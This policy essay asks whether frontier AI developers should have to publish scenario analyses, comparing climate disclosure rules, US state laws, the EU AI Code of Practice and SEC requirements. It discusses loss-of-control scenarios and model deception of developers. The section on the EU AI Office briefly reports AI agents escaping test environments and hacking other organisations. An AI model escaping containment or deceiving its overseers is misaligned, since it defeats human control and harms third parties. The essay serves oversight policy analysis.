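# Should Frontier AI Developers Be Required to Disclose Scenario Analyses?

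## What scenario analysis is and how it became a disclosure rule

Scenario analysis is a way of planning for an uncertain future in which an organisation describes several plausible futures and works out how it and its plans would fare in each. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell established the method in business and has used it since the early 1970s to weigh its strategic options. In the past decade, thousands of companies have also begun to publish their results, largely because of climate reporting rules. Many of these results are generic.

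Governments could put a similar duty on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each would have to explain how it would cope if AI capabilities suddenly outpaced its safeguards, if people used its models to cause serious harm, or if humans lost control of the systems. It is unclear whether regulators and investors would learn much from the answers. Few people have proposed exactly this mandate, so much of the argument comes from climate reporting, bank supervision and the wider debate about AI transparency.

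### What counts as a scenario

The working definition comes from the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), whose recommendations spread climate scenario reporting. TCFD's *The Use of Scenario Analysis in Disclosure of Climate-Related Risks and Opportunities* (2017) describes a scenario as a path of development leading to a particular outcome. A scenario should be plausible, internally consistent and relevant to the organisation's strategy or finances. It should also challenge conventional assumptions, and the scenarios in a set should differ in structure rather than vary a single theme.

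A forecast usually gives the most probable course of events, and anyone can check it afterwards. A scenario describes a possible course of events without claiming it will happen, so events cannot prove it wrong in the same way. This makes scenario analysis useful when probabilities are unknown, but it also makes a lazy analysis hard to catch.

People use "stress test" in two ways. The TCFD treats stress testing as a form of scenario analysis, and gives the example of ICBC, a Chinese bank that assessed how environmental factors would affect the credit risk of its loans. In bank supervision, the term usually has a narrower meaning, in which a regulator sets an adverse scenario and either the firm or the regulator calculates its effect on the firm. The narrower sense is the useful one here because the regulator chooses the scenario instead of the firm.

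Scenario analysis differs from capability testing, in which evaluators give an existing AI model tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and measure how well it does. A scenario analysis might start from the test result and cover what would happen if the next model did far better than the developer had planned for, including which safeguards would stop working, what the developer would do about it, and how quickly.

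### A cement maker under two carbon prices

The IFRS Foundation oversees the main climate reporting standard. Its teaching slides, *Climate resilience and climate-related scenario analysis requirements in IFRS S2* (2026), break scenario analysis into steps. A company assesses its exposure and its skills, chooses its scenarios and methods, interprets the results, and then discloses them.

Suppose a cement maker emits 1 million tonnes of CO2 a year, earns a profit of $100 million and pays nothing for its emissions. It is clearly exposed to any future charge on them. Cleaner fuel would cut only part of its emissions, because much of the CO2 comes out of the limestone as the kiln heats it.

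The company picks two futures. In one, the government phases in a carbon price that reaches $50 a tonne by 2035, and builders keep buying ordinary cement. In the other, the price reaches $150 by 2030, importers pay the same charge, and public works departments start to specify low-carbon cement. Varying these conditions together makes this a scenario analysis. If the company changed only the carbon price, it would be doing what the TCFD calls sensitivity analysis, which isolates the effect of a particular variable.

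If the company passes none of the cost on to customers, at $50 a tonne it pays $50 million and its profit halves. At $100 it breaks even, and at $150 it pays $150 million and loses $50 million.

Interpreting the numbers is harder. To break even at $150 a tonne, the company would have to pass a third of the carbon cost on to its customers or cut its emissions by a third at no cost. Whether it could do either depends on its competitors, the age of its kilns and its access to capital.

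The company would then name the two scenarios and their sources in its annual report, along with the years and plants they cover and its assumptions about carbon policy, demand and technology. It would report the fall to $50 million in one scenario and the loss in the other, and say that it does not know how much of the cost its customers would bear. It would also describe its planned response, which might be to refit the larger kiln with money already set aside and to close the older one if the carbon price passed $100. After reading this, an investor who expects high carbon prices could, for instance, sell the shares or ask why the company is still spending on the older kiln.

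### From planning tool to reporting standard

In April 2015, the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors asked the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, to examine how the financial sector could take account of climate change. That December, during the Paris climate conference, the FSB (2015) announced the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD). The businessman Michael Bloomberg chaired it, and its members came from the private sector. They were to design voluntary disclosures that companies could make to lenders, insurers and investors. Bloomberg argued that there was too little transparency about climate risk, and that more would make markets more efficient and economies more resilient. On this view, disclosure works because people with money at stake read it and act on it.

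*Recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures*, the final report published in June 2017, set out eleven disclosures under four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. One asked companies to describe how resilient their strategy was under different climate scenarios, including one in which warming stays at 2°C or below. The task force reasoned that past data would be a poor guide because the largest effects were years away, their timing and size were uncertain, and efforts to deal with climate change had no historical precedent. It accepted that the exercise would be largely qualitative for many organisations, but wanted more rigour from those more exposed to climate risk.

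Companies took up the recommendations unevenly. The FSB reported that only 4% disclosed in line with all eleven for fiscal year 2022. By then the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), part of the IFRS Foundation, which also has a board for accounting standards, was working on a firmer version. The ISSB's *Basis for Conclusions on IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures* explains that the board was responding to investors and lenders who wanted more consistent, comparable and verifiable information. The ISSB issued its climate standard, IFRS S2, in June 2023. The TCFD disbanded that October, and the IFRS Foundation took over monitoring companies' progress.

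IFRS S2 replaced the TCFD's "should" with "shall", turning a recommendation into a requirement, but the standard has legal effect only in countries that write it into their own rules.

### What IFRS S2 requires

Paragraph 22 of the ISSB's *IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures* (2023) requires a company to use scenario analysis to assess its climate resilience, meaning its capacity to adjust to climate-related changes, developments and uncertainties. The company must then disclose enough for investors and lenders to understand how resilient its strategy and business model are.

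In one part of the disclosure, the company reports the results. It explains what the assessment implies for its strategy, including how it would need to respond to the effects it found, and which significant uncertainties it considered. It also describes its capacity to adapt over the short, medium and long term: how flexible its finances are, whether it could redeploy, upgrade or shut down existing assets, and what difference its current and planned investments make. The cement maker would discuss its two kilns in this part.

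The rest concerns how and when the company did the analysis. The company reports which scenarios it used, where they came from, whether they were diverse, why it thought them relevant, and which time horizons and operations they covered. It states its key assumptions about climate policy, the wider economy, regional conditions, energy use and technology. It also gives the reporting period in which it did the analysis.

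That last item matters because the analysis can be old. The ISSB requires a company to assess its resilience every year, but lets it rerun the underlying scenarios in line with its strategic planning cycle, for example every three to five years. This is reasonable for a company whose assets last for decades, as a cement kiln does. AI developers release new models several times a year, so a three-year-old scenario analysis would describe a different technology.

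The standard also limits how much work a company must do. The company must consider all "reasonable and supportable" information available at the reporting date "without undue cost or effort". This information can be numerical or descriptive, internal or external, and covers past events, present conditions and forecasts. The ISSB sets no figure for undue cost, which depends on the company's exposure, skills and resources. In the IFRS Foundation's invented examples, a large energy company that models four scenarios quantitatively and a mid-sized consumer goods company, new to scenario analysis, that describes three as narratives both comply.

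The relief is limited. A company with high exposure and the necessary skills or resources has to use the more advanced quantitative approach, and a company with enough money cannot use a lack of expertise as an excuse for long. Scenarios that authoritative bodies publish free of charge count as available without undue cost. If lawmakers copied this wording for AI, frontier developers would presumably face the stricter requirements, since few companies are more exposed to the relevant risks or employ more people able to analyse them.

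### Carrying the idea over to AI

Three kinds of scenario are relevant to frontier developers. In a capability jump, AI models' abilities grow faster or further than a developer planned for when designing its safeguards. Misuse means that people deliberately use a model to cause serious harm, for example by attacking a power grid. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of their developers or users in ways people cannot readily stop or reverse. The scenarios can overlap because a capability jump might make the other two more likely.

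None of them comes with anything like a carbon price. The cement maker could multiply its emissions by a price per tonne, but a developer analyzing loss of control has no agreed unit for a similar calculation. The developer could still be specific about which systems it would shut down, who has the authority to do so and how long that would take.

Another mismatch is that IFRS S2 covers only risks that could reasonably be expected to affect the company's own prospects, such as its cash flows or its cost of borrowing. That scope suits a cement maker facing a carbon price, but much of the feared harm from AI would fall on people who are neither shareholders nor customers of the developer. If the rule were copied word for word, an attack carried out with a developer's model would matter only to the extent that it led to lawsuits, lost sales or new regulation. That may be enough for an investor,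 but it is a strange way to inform a regulator responsible for public safety.

So the intended reader matters. Investors want to know how a scenario would affect the company's value. Regulators may want to know whether a safeguard would hold, and could receive confidential details that would be dangerous to publish. The public also has an interest, but is less able than investors or regulators to check what it reads.

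A rule could require the developer to disclose only a list of the scenarios it considered, or also its assumptions, estimated effects and planned responses. The less the rule requires, the more easily a developer can satisfy it with boilerplate, text so general that another company could use it unchanged. If the cement maker had written only that it had considered a range of climate scenarios and believed its strategy to be resilient, a bank or a supermarket could have published the same sentence. In 2017 the TCFD told organisations to avoid "generic or boilerplate disclosures".

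A company complies ritually when it meets the form of a rule without doing the analysis or making the decisions the rule was meant to bring about. Even a specific, well-written disclosure can be ritual compliance. For example, consultants might model the $150 case in detail for a report that nobody who decides about kilns reads. The TCFD tried to guard against this too, by saying that scenario analyses should rest on information the organisation uses in its own investment decisions and risk management, but a reader outside the company has little way to tell whether they do.

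During the TCFD's consultation, respondents asked it to specify standard scenarios so that results would be easier to compare. It chose a 2°C scenario as a common reference point and left companies to pick two or three more. IFRS S2 doesn't specify any scenarios because, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Comparison IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures with the TCFD recommendations* (2023), the relevant ones depend on what a company does, where it operates and which risks it faces. Australia's version doesn't specify any either, but the country's accounting standard-setter, AASB (2026), reminds companies that the Corporations Act has its own scenario requirements.

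It is reasonable to let companies choose their own scenarios, because a wildfire insurer and a cement maker have little use for the same one. That reason is weaker for frontier AI developers, which resemble each other far more closely. The freedom to choose also lets a company pick mild scenarios. A cement maker could test carbon prices only up to $50 a tonne and truthfully report that it stays profitable. IFRS S2 would require it to justify that choice and say whether any of its scenarios matched the latest international climate agreement, but the standard doesn't specify a carbon price it must test.

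## What the law already makes frontier developers disclose

No law yet requires a frontier developer to publish a scenario analysis. The EU comes closest, with a code of practice that commits developers to write scenarios for each serious risk they identify and to report the results to a regulator, mostly in confidence. California, New York and Illinois have laws on published safety frameworks and incident reports, and US securities law makes listed companies warn investors about important risks. In Europe, a scenario mandate would mostly let more people read work that developers have already promised to do, while in the United States it would create a new legal duty.

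### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the country's first frontier AI safety legislation.

The law covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

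The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. This definition covers loss of control and some misuse, but it would seem to exclude an attack on a power grid by a gang that directed the model at every step.

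A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the capability thresholds at which the developer thinks a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it assesses models against them, and which safeguards it applies as a result. It must also cover the developer's use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased models against theft, its response to incidents, and the risks from using its models internally. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

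A threshold works somewhat like a scenario, because it commits the developer to a response if a model turns out to have a particular capability. But SB 53 doesn't require the developer to say when it expects to cross a threshold, what it would do if the safeguards weren't ready, or how it would handle one model crossing several thresholds at once. A useful analysis of a capability jump would have to cover all three.

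The law's other public document is the transparency report, which a developer publishes when it releases a new or substantially modified model. In it, a large developer must summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators took part, which can be not at all. The report covers the model being released, so readers learn little about the next one.

SB 53 requires large developers to send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. They may be the most valuable disclosure in the law, because a developer may use a powerful model internally long before releasing it. But their value depends on what the developer put into the assessment,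 and SB 53 doesn't prescribe a method or any scenarios.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts as an incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model to get around its developer's controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This definition is so narrow that a developer might have nothing to report under this law if its model escaped a test environment and broke into another company's computers.

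Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and explain why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A later section discusses how redaction affects candour.

The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of revenue for a developer just large enough for the full duties to apply, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. No outside auditor has to check any of the documents. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report violations, and for now they may be the most likely source of evidence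 that a company is not following its framework.

### New York, Illinois and attempts to override them

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in 2025. The original bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after the legislature agreed to drop the ban and bring the text close to SB 53. From January 2027, large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

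Illinois followed in July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the three states' laws very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois requires outside audits. Large developers will need one every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, but the audit and framework duties start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

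The audits address the obvious weakness of SB 53, which is that it requires no independent review, but they don't add scenario analyses. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that Illinois took many of its core obligations, including the framework, from the other two states. An auditor can check whether a developer followed its framework, but if the framework doesn't cover what happens when capabilities advance faster than safeguards, the auditor has no such plan to check.

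Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers think the three laws have become a de facto national standard, since developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. This standard could be short-lived, because federal politicians have tried repeatedly to override state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a proposed moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute.

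In 2026 the attempts to override state laws moved into bills that would also regulate developers. A bipartisan House draft in June would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July one of its sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act with Republican Scott Franklin and other cosponsors. It would set uniform national standards for risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. The lawmakers' summary, as relayed in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), doesn't mention scenarios.

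Senators were drafting a stronger bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on Reuters, reports that the draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators, including Senate Majority Leader John Thune, had not published a text and disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

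Congress does not appear to have passed any of these proposals. If it does pass one, states might no longer be able to add a requirement for scenario reports, depending on the federal law's wording. SB 53 already lets California accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

### Scenarios in the EU's Code of Practice

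The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks specific to frontier models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. One way to comply is to follow the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show that it meets the Act's requirements by other means. The Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed.

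The part of the Code that matters here is its safety and security chapter, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signatories must consider at least four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people

They also look for other systemic risks that their models might pose. For every risk they identify, they promise to develop "appropriate systemic risk scenarios", including an appropriate number of scenarios and level of detail.

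That sentence is the Code's entire scenario requirement. The glossary defines a systemic risk scenario only as one in which a systemic risk from a model might materialise. Unlike the TCFD's guidance, the Code doesn't describe what makes a good set of scenarios. It doesn't supply reference scenarios either, so two developers could study quite different cyberattacks and both comply.

The Code is more demanding about what happens next. Signatories use the scenarios to model each risk, which means specifying the pathways by which harm could come about, and then estimate its probability and severity. Suppose a developer examines an attack on hospital computers. It assumes that 20 criminal groups a year would try to use its model, that 10% of them would get past its safeguards, and that 5% of those would then succeed. Multiplying these gives 0.1 successful attacks a year, or one a decade. If a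 more capable model raised the last figure to 50%, the estimate would become one attack a year, even if the safeguards worked exactly as well as before. (The numbers are invented, and real ones would be much less certain. The Code also accepts verbal ratings such as "moderate".)

The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, and it promises not to go ahead with a model whose risks are unacceptable. IFRS S2 has no equivalent, so a cement maker can report that a high carbon price would bankrupt it and carry on as before. On paper, this link to a decision is the Code's best protection against compliance in form only. The protection is weakened because the developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, although it has to justify them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

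The Code also differs from IFRS S2 in that its scenarios examine how the developer's model could harm others, rather than how outside changes could affect the company. They focus less on how the developer's own plans would fare if progress differed from what it expected.

Several scattered provisions of the Code bear on a capability jump. Developers estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached, and give their assumptions and uncertainties. When they judge whether a risk is acceptable, they leave a safety margin for, among other things, improvements in capability after the assessment. They list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which their case for releasing the model would no longer hold. They also outline how they intend to develop the model over the next six months, how later models may differ, and which new safeguards they plan. A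 developer that combined all this into one account would have most of a capability-jump scenario. The Code doesn't require this, and a developer may give its timeline estimate in one document and its planned safeguards in another without ever relating the two.

### What the AI Office sees and what it can do

The AI Office receives the developer's framework and, for each model, a Model Report. The report describes how the developer identified the risks, the results of its risk modelling, its estimates, all relevant test results, its safeguards and their limitations, and its reasons for going ahead. It also includes any available reports from independent evaluators, or the reason none took part. Developers must normally submit the Model Report by the time they put the model on the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. They generally update the reports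 for their most capable models at least every six months, far more often than companies must redo their climate scenarios under IFRS S2.

The public sees much less than the regulator. Developers have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken a safeguard. The published version of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the safeguards, but it doesn't have to include any scenarios. So Europe already requires much of what a mandate to inform the regulator would cover, but investors and outside researchers have gained little from it.

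The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Code is voluntary, so the fines are for breaking the Act, but a developer that signed the Code and then wrote no scenarios would have trouble arguing that it had assessed its risks properly. The Commission says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", and uses its formal powers where these are not enough.

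The Act may soon face its first serious test. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing their replies and that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents that happened during testing. That question also matters for scenario disclosure, because some of the most important loss-of-control scenarios start inside the company before release, and it would be awkward if the law's strongest powers didn't cover them.

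A scenario report is worth little if no qualified person has time to challenge it, however strong the powers behind it. The Code's chairs urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. They also complained that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following the frontier of AI development and thinking about what it meant for the Office's work. More recently, the organisation Pour Demain found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement ahead and recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

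### What US investors are entitled to know

US securities law protects investors, and it applies to companies that sell securities to the public or list them on an exchange, whatever their business. A private developer comes under its regular reporting rules only when it goes public or otherwise has to register its securities.

The two most important rules are in Regulation S-K, issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Item 105 requires a company to discuss the material factors that make an investment in it speculative or risky, and to explain how each one affects the company. Item 303 requires management to describe known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on results such as revenue or income.

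Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court said that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its size. A 1% chance of losing $50 billion is an expected loss of $500 million, so even an unlikely disaster can be material to a large developer.

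Item 105 might therefore require a listed developer to mention misuse or loss of control. But the company can comply by naming the risk and saying that it might lead to lawsuits, regulation or a damaged reputation. It doesn't have to describe a sequence of events, estimate the loss or provide a plan. The SEC discourages risk factors that could apply to any company, and makes companies put them at the end under a separate heading. This only mildly deters boilerplate, because a company can make a warning specific to AI and still say very little.

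Item 303 looks more promising because it covers the future, but it requires disclosure only of trends or uncertainties that management knows about and that are reasonably likely to have a material effect. The SEC treats "reasonably likely" as a lower bar than "more likely than not" but a higher one than "remote". Steady growth in the cost of computing power easily meets both conditions. However, management may honestly consider a sudden capability jump, or an AI system escaping control, to be remote. Item 303 then lets the company leave out such events, even though they are the ones for which scenario analysis is most useful.

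In March 2024, the SEC adopted a rule that would have required a company to describe its climate scenario analysis, but only if it already used one and had concluded from it that a climate risk was reasonably likely to affect the company materially. The SEC suspended the rule the following month while opponents challenged it in court, and stopped defending it in March 2025.

Even a securities filing that met every requirement could, like a disclosure under IFRS S2, omit harm to the public that never costs the company anything. SB 53 has the opposite gap because it does not count a fall in the value of shares as property damage. A model could therefore wipe out its developer's market value without creating a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

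| Instrument | Is a scenario required? | Who sees the disclosure | Who checks it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | The public sees frameworks and transparency reports; the state receives internal-use summaries and incident reports in confidence | No compulsory audit; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | The public sees frameworks; the state receives incident reports | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
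| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (from January 2027) | Apparently not | The public sees safety practices; the state receives incident reports | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | Fines, with a separate limit for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes for signatories of the Code, who choose the scenarios | The AI Office sees the risk modelling results; the public sees a summary at most | The AI Office, and in some cases independent evaluators | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; restriction or recall of the model |
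| US securities law, Items 105 and 303 | No | Investors and the public | SEC staff review filings; no audit of risk factors | SEC penalties and investor lawsuits |

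## The case for requiring public scenario reports

Supporters of more disclosure argue that frontier developers know things about the near future of AI that everyone else needs to know, and that they won't publish enough unless the law makes them. Current law does little to make them publish scenarios. In the EU, scenarios go to a regulator, and the American states don't ask for any. The closest proposals call for related documents, such as safety cases and risk reports, so the case for public scenario reports has to rely on arguments made for those.

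### What people have proposed

In October 2024, soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the policy analyst Dean Ball and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published a joint proposal, the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*. They disagreed about the bill but agreed that the public should know what is coming in AI. Under their proposal, a developer would announce when it first observed a major new capability, but wouldn't have to explain how it achieved it. It would also publish its safety cases, which are its arguments that its models won't cause a catastrophe, with redactions where necessary. No regulator would have to approve the safety cases, but outside scientists could read and criticise them.

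Ball and Kokotajlo's main reason for requiring public scenario reports is democratic. The leading companies do more and more of the most advanced research and rarely publish it, so voters and legislators are debating a technology they can't see. Ball and Kokotajlo thought a company could conceivably build a system of world-changing capability almost entirely in secret, with perhaps a few senior officials aware of it. This is the best argument for making the reports public, because confidential reports to a regulator would only add to the number of officials who know.

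*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also urged developers to start producing and sharing safety cases. The essay *Focus transparency on risk reports not safety cases* recommends public risk reports instead, arguing that people who have to write a safety case will look for reasons to think the model is safe. A risk report would collect the evidence for and against catastrophic risk now and in the near future, including employees' views on future capabilities. Governments could make such reports compulsory. A scenario report might reduce the bias further, because a developer asked about a safeguard that has already failed can't answer by arguing that it will hold.

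Other proposals concern the models that developers use internally. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call for standardised reports on how far companies have automated their own research. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose that developers disclose sudden gains in areas such as cyberattack, and how they plan to respond to worrying model behaviour. But neither paper endorses full public reports. Chan and colleagues want the reports to go to governments and auditors, and Charnock and colleagues would publish only summaries of the sensitive parts.

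The most prominent official call for openness came on 30 November 2026, when the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails that Burnham wants countries to agree on. One would keep governments and the public informed about the risks, "with developers open about what they know and quick to report incidents". Another would let independent experts check how developers manage those risks. Britain hopes to reach agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027. The announcement doesn't mention scenarios, but negotiators could read "what they know" to include a developer's forecasts and emergency plans.

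Requiring developers to publish a few scenarios is modest compared with what some people propose. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the US and China would jointly regulate frontier AI. Roughly speaking, everyone would be able to see anything that any AI researcher can see, and run the same experiments.

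### Why good companies don't simply volunteer

A well-prepared developer would seem to have good reason to publish its scenarios without a law. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each gave a precise version of this idea, now called the unravelling result. In their models, readers treat silence as bad news, so every company with anything better than the worst news discloses it.

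Suppose three developers have each analysed how they would cope with a capability jump. Given what they found, the best-prepared is worth $90 billion, the next $60 billion and the worst $30 billion. Investors know these three values but not which developer has which. Publishing an analysis is free, and developers cannot lie in it.

If all three stay silent, investors value each at the average, $60 billion. The best-prepared developer therefore publishes, and its value rises to $90 billion. The two silent developers must be worth $60 billion and $30 billion, so investors now value each at $45 billion. That gives the middle developer a reason to publish too. Investors can then work out that the one still silent is worth $30 billion.

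Now suppose that publishing costs a developer $20 billion because its rivals learn from the report. The best-prepared developer still publishes, since it would be worth $70 billion after that cost and only $60 billion if it stayed silent. But the middle developer would be worth $40 billion if it published and $45 billion if it didn't, so it stays silent, and investors can't tell it from the worst-prepared one. If the cost were above $30 billion, even the best-prepared developer would stay silent.

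The result also fails when readers can't tell whether a company has the information at all. Make publishing free again, and add three developers that have never done the analysis and are worth $60 billion each on average. They have nothing to publish. The best-prepared and middle developers publish as before, but the worst can now hide among the newcomers. The four silent developers are worth (3 × 60 + 30) / 4 = $52.5 billion on average, so silence makes the worst-prepared one look $22.5 billion more valuable than it is. (The economists Robert Verrecchia and Ronald Dye worked out these two exceptions in the 1980s.)

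Both exceptions probably apply to AI. A detailed scenario could help competitors, and outsiders can't easily find out whether a developer has seriously worked through a loss-of-control scenario. A legal duty to do the analysis and publish it would remove the excuse of never having looked. Publishing could still help competitors, although each developer would at least get to read its rivals' reports in return. The example also assumes that nobody can lie, but a real developer could make a weak plan sound strong.

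Legal scholars have used similar reasoning to defend mandatory climate disclosure. In *Mandatory Corporate Climate Disclosures*, Armour, Enriques and Wetzer (2021) argue that without a mandate, companies disclose too little because they fear helping competitors and because managers benefit from knowing more than investors. A company's disclosure also helps investors value other companies, but the company earns nothing from this. This last point may apply even more strongly to AI. The leading developers use similar methods, so if one explained how soon it expected to automate its research, readers would learn something about its rivals' prospects too.

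### Harm to people outside the company

Even if developers volunteered everything that mattered to their share price, they could leave out harm they never have to pay for. If criminals used a model to do $10 billion of damage to hospitals, and the courts made the developer pay $1 billion, the other $9 billion would matter to the hospitals but not to an investor who cares only about returns.

Climate change poses the same problem. Armour and colleagues would prefer a carbon tax to disclosure, but regard a sufficient tax as politically out of reach. They support disclosure as a second-best, hoping that better information will lead some investors to press companies about the harm they do to others. An index fund, for example, has reason to do this because it owns shares in companies that suffer from climate change as well as in those that cause it.

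The investor case for climate disclosure applies only partly to AI. An index fund also owns businesses that a large cyberattack would hit, so it has a financial reason to want developers to be careful. But climate disclosure is meant to help investors move money among thousands of companies, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. An investor who fears a loss of control over AI can hardly avoid the danger by selling one developer's shares and buying another's.

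The argument for public AI reports must therefore depend more on their value to other readers. If a developer wrote that its next model might find software flaws ten times faster, a hospital group could bring forward its security upgrades, and legislators could ask whether the developer should release the model at all.

*Mandating Disclosure of Climate-Related Financial Risk*, by Condon, Ladin and colleagues, argues that poor climate disclosure prevents investors from allocating capital well, regulators from overseeing companies, and companies from managing their own risks. Official guidance and voluntary standards had produced filings that were often incomplete or boilerplate, so the paper calls for binding rules to yield comparable, specific information useful for decisions. Voluntary AI disclosure could well fail in the same way, but that wouldn't show that compulsory disclosure works.

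### Why testing today's models isn't enough

Developers know more than anyone else about what they are about to build. Shortly before announcing the compact, Burnham pressed the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on what they were seeing in their research. Most people who might be affected can't question those executives themselves.

Developers also plan well ahead. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) quotes OpenAI's internal goals of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. A useful scenario report would explain what the company would do if the automated researcher arrived a year early, in March 2027. It would also identify which safeguards would be unfinished and whether the company would wait for them.

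Test results for today's model and safeguards are weak evidence about a much more capable successor. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham that there was no reliable evidence that current techniques could ensure the safety of more capable systems.

If progress speeds up, test results will also go out of date sooner. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI did all AI research, the pace of progress could rise tenfold within about 18 months. At that pace, a developer that updated its report to the EU's AI Office every six months would make about five years' worth of progress, at today's rate, between reports. The estimate rests on limited data and assumes that nothing else, such as a shortage of computing power, slows progress. But even a much smaller acceleration would leave little time to devise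 a response, so Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare theirs in advance.

Testing safeguards separately can also miss how they fail together. Condon and colleagues describe how Hurricane Harvey flooded a chemical plant in the Houston area in 2017. The flood knocked out both the main and backup power, so the cooling stopped and the chemicals exploded. An inspector who had tested the backup system in dry weather might have found nothing wrong with it.

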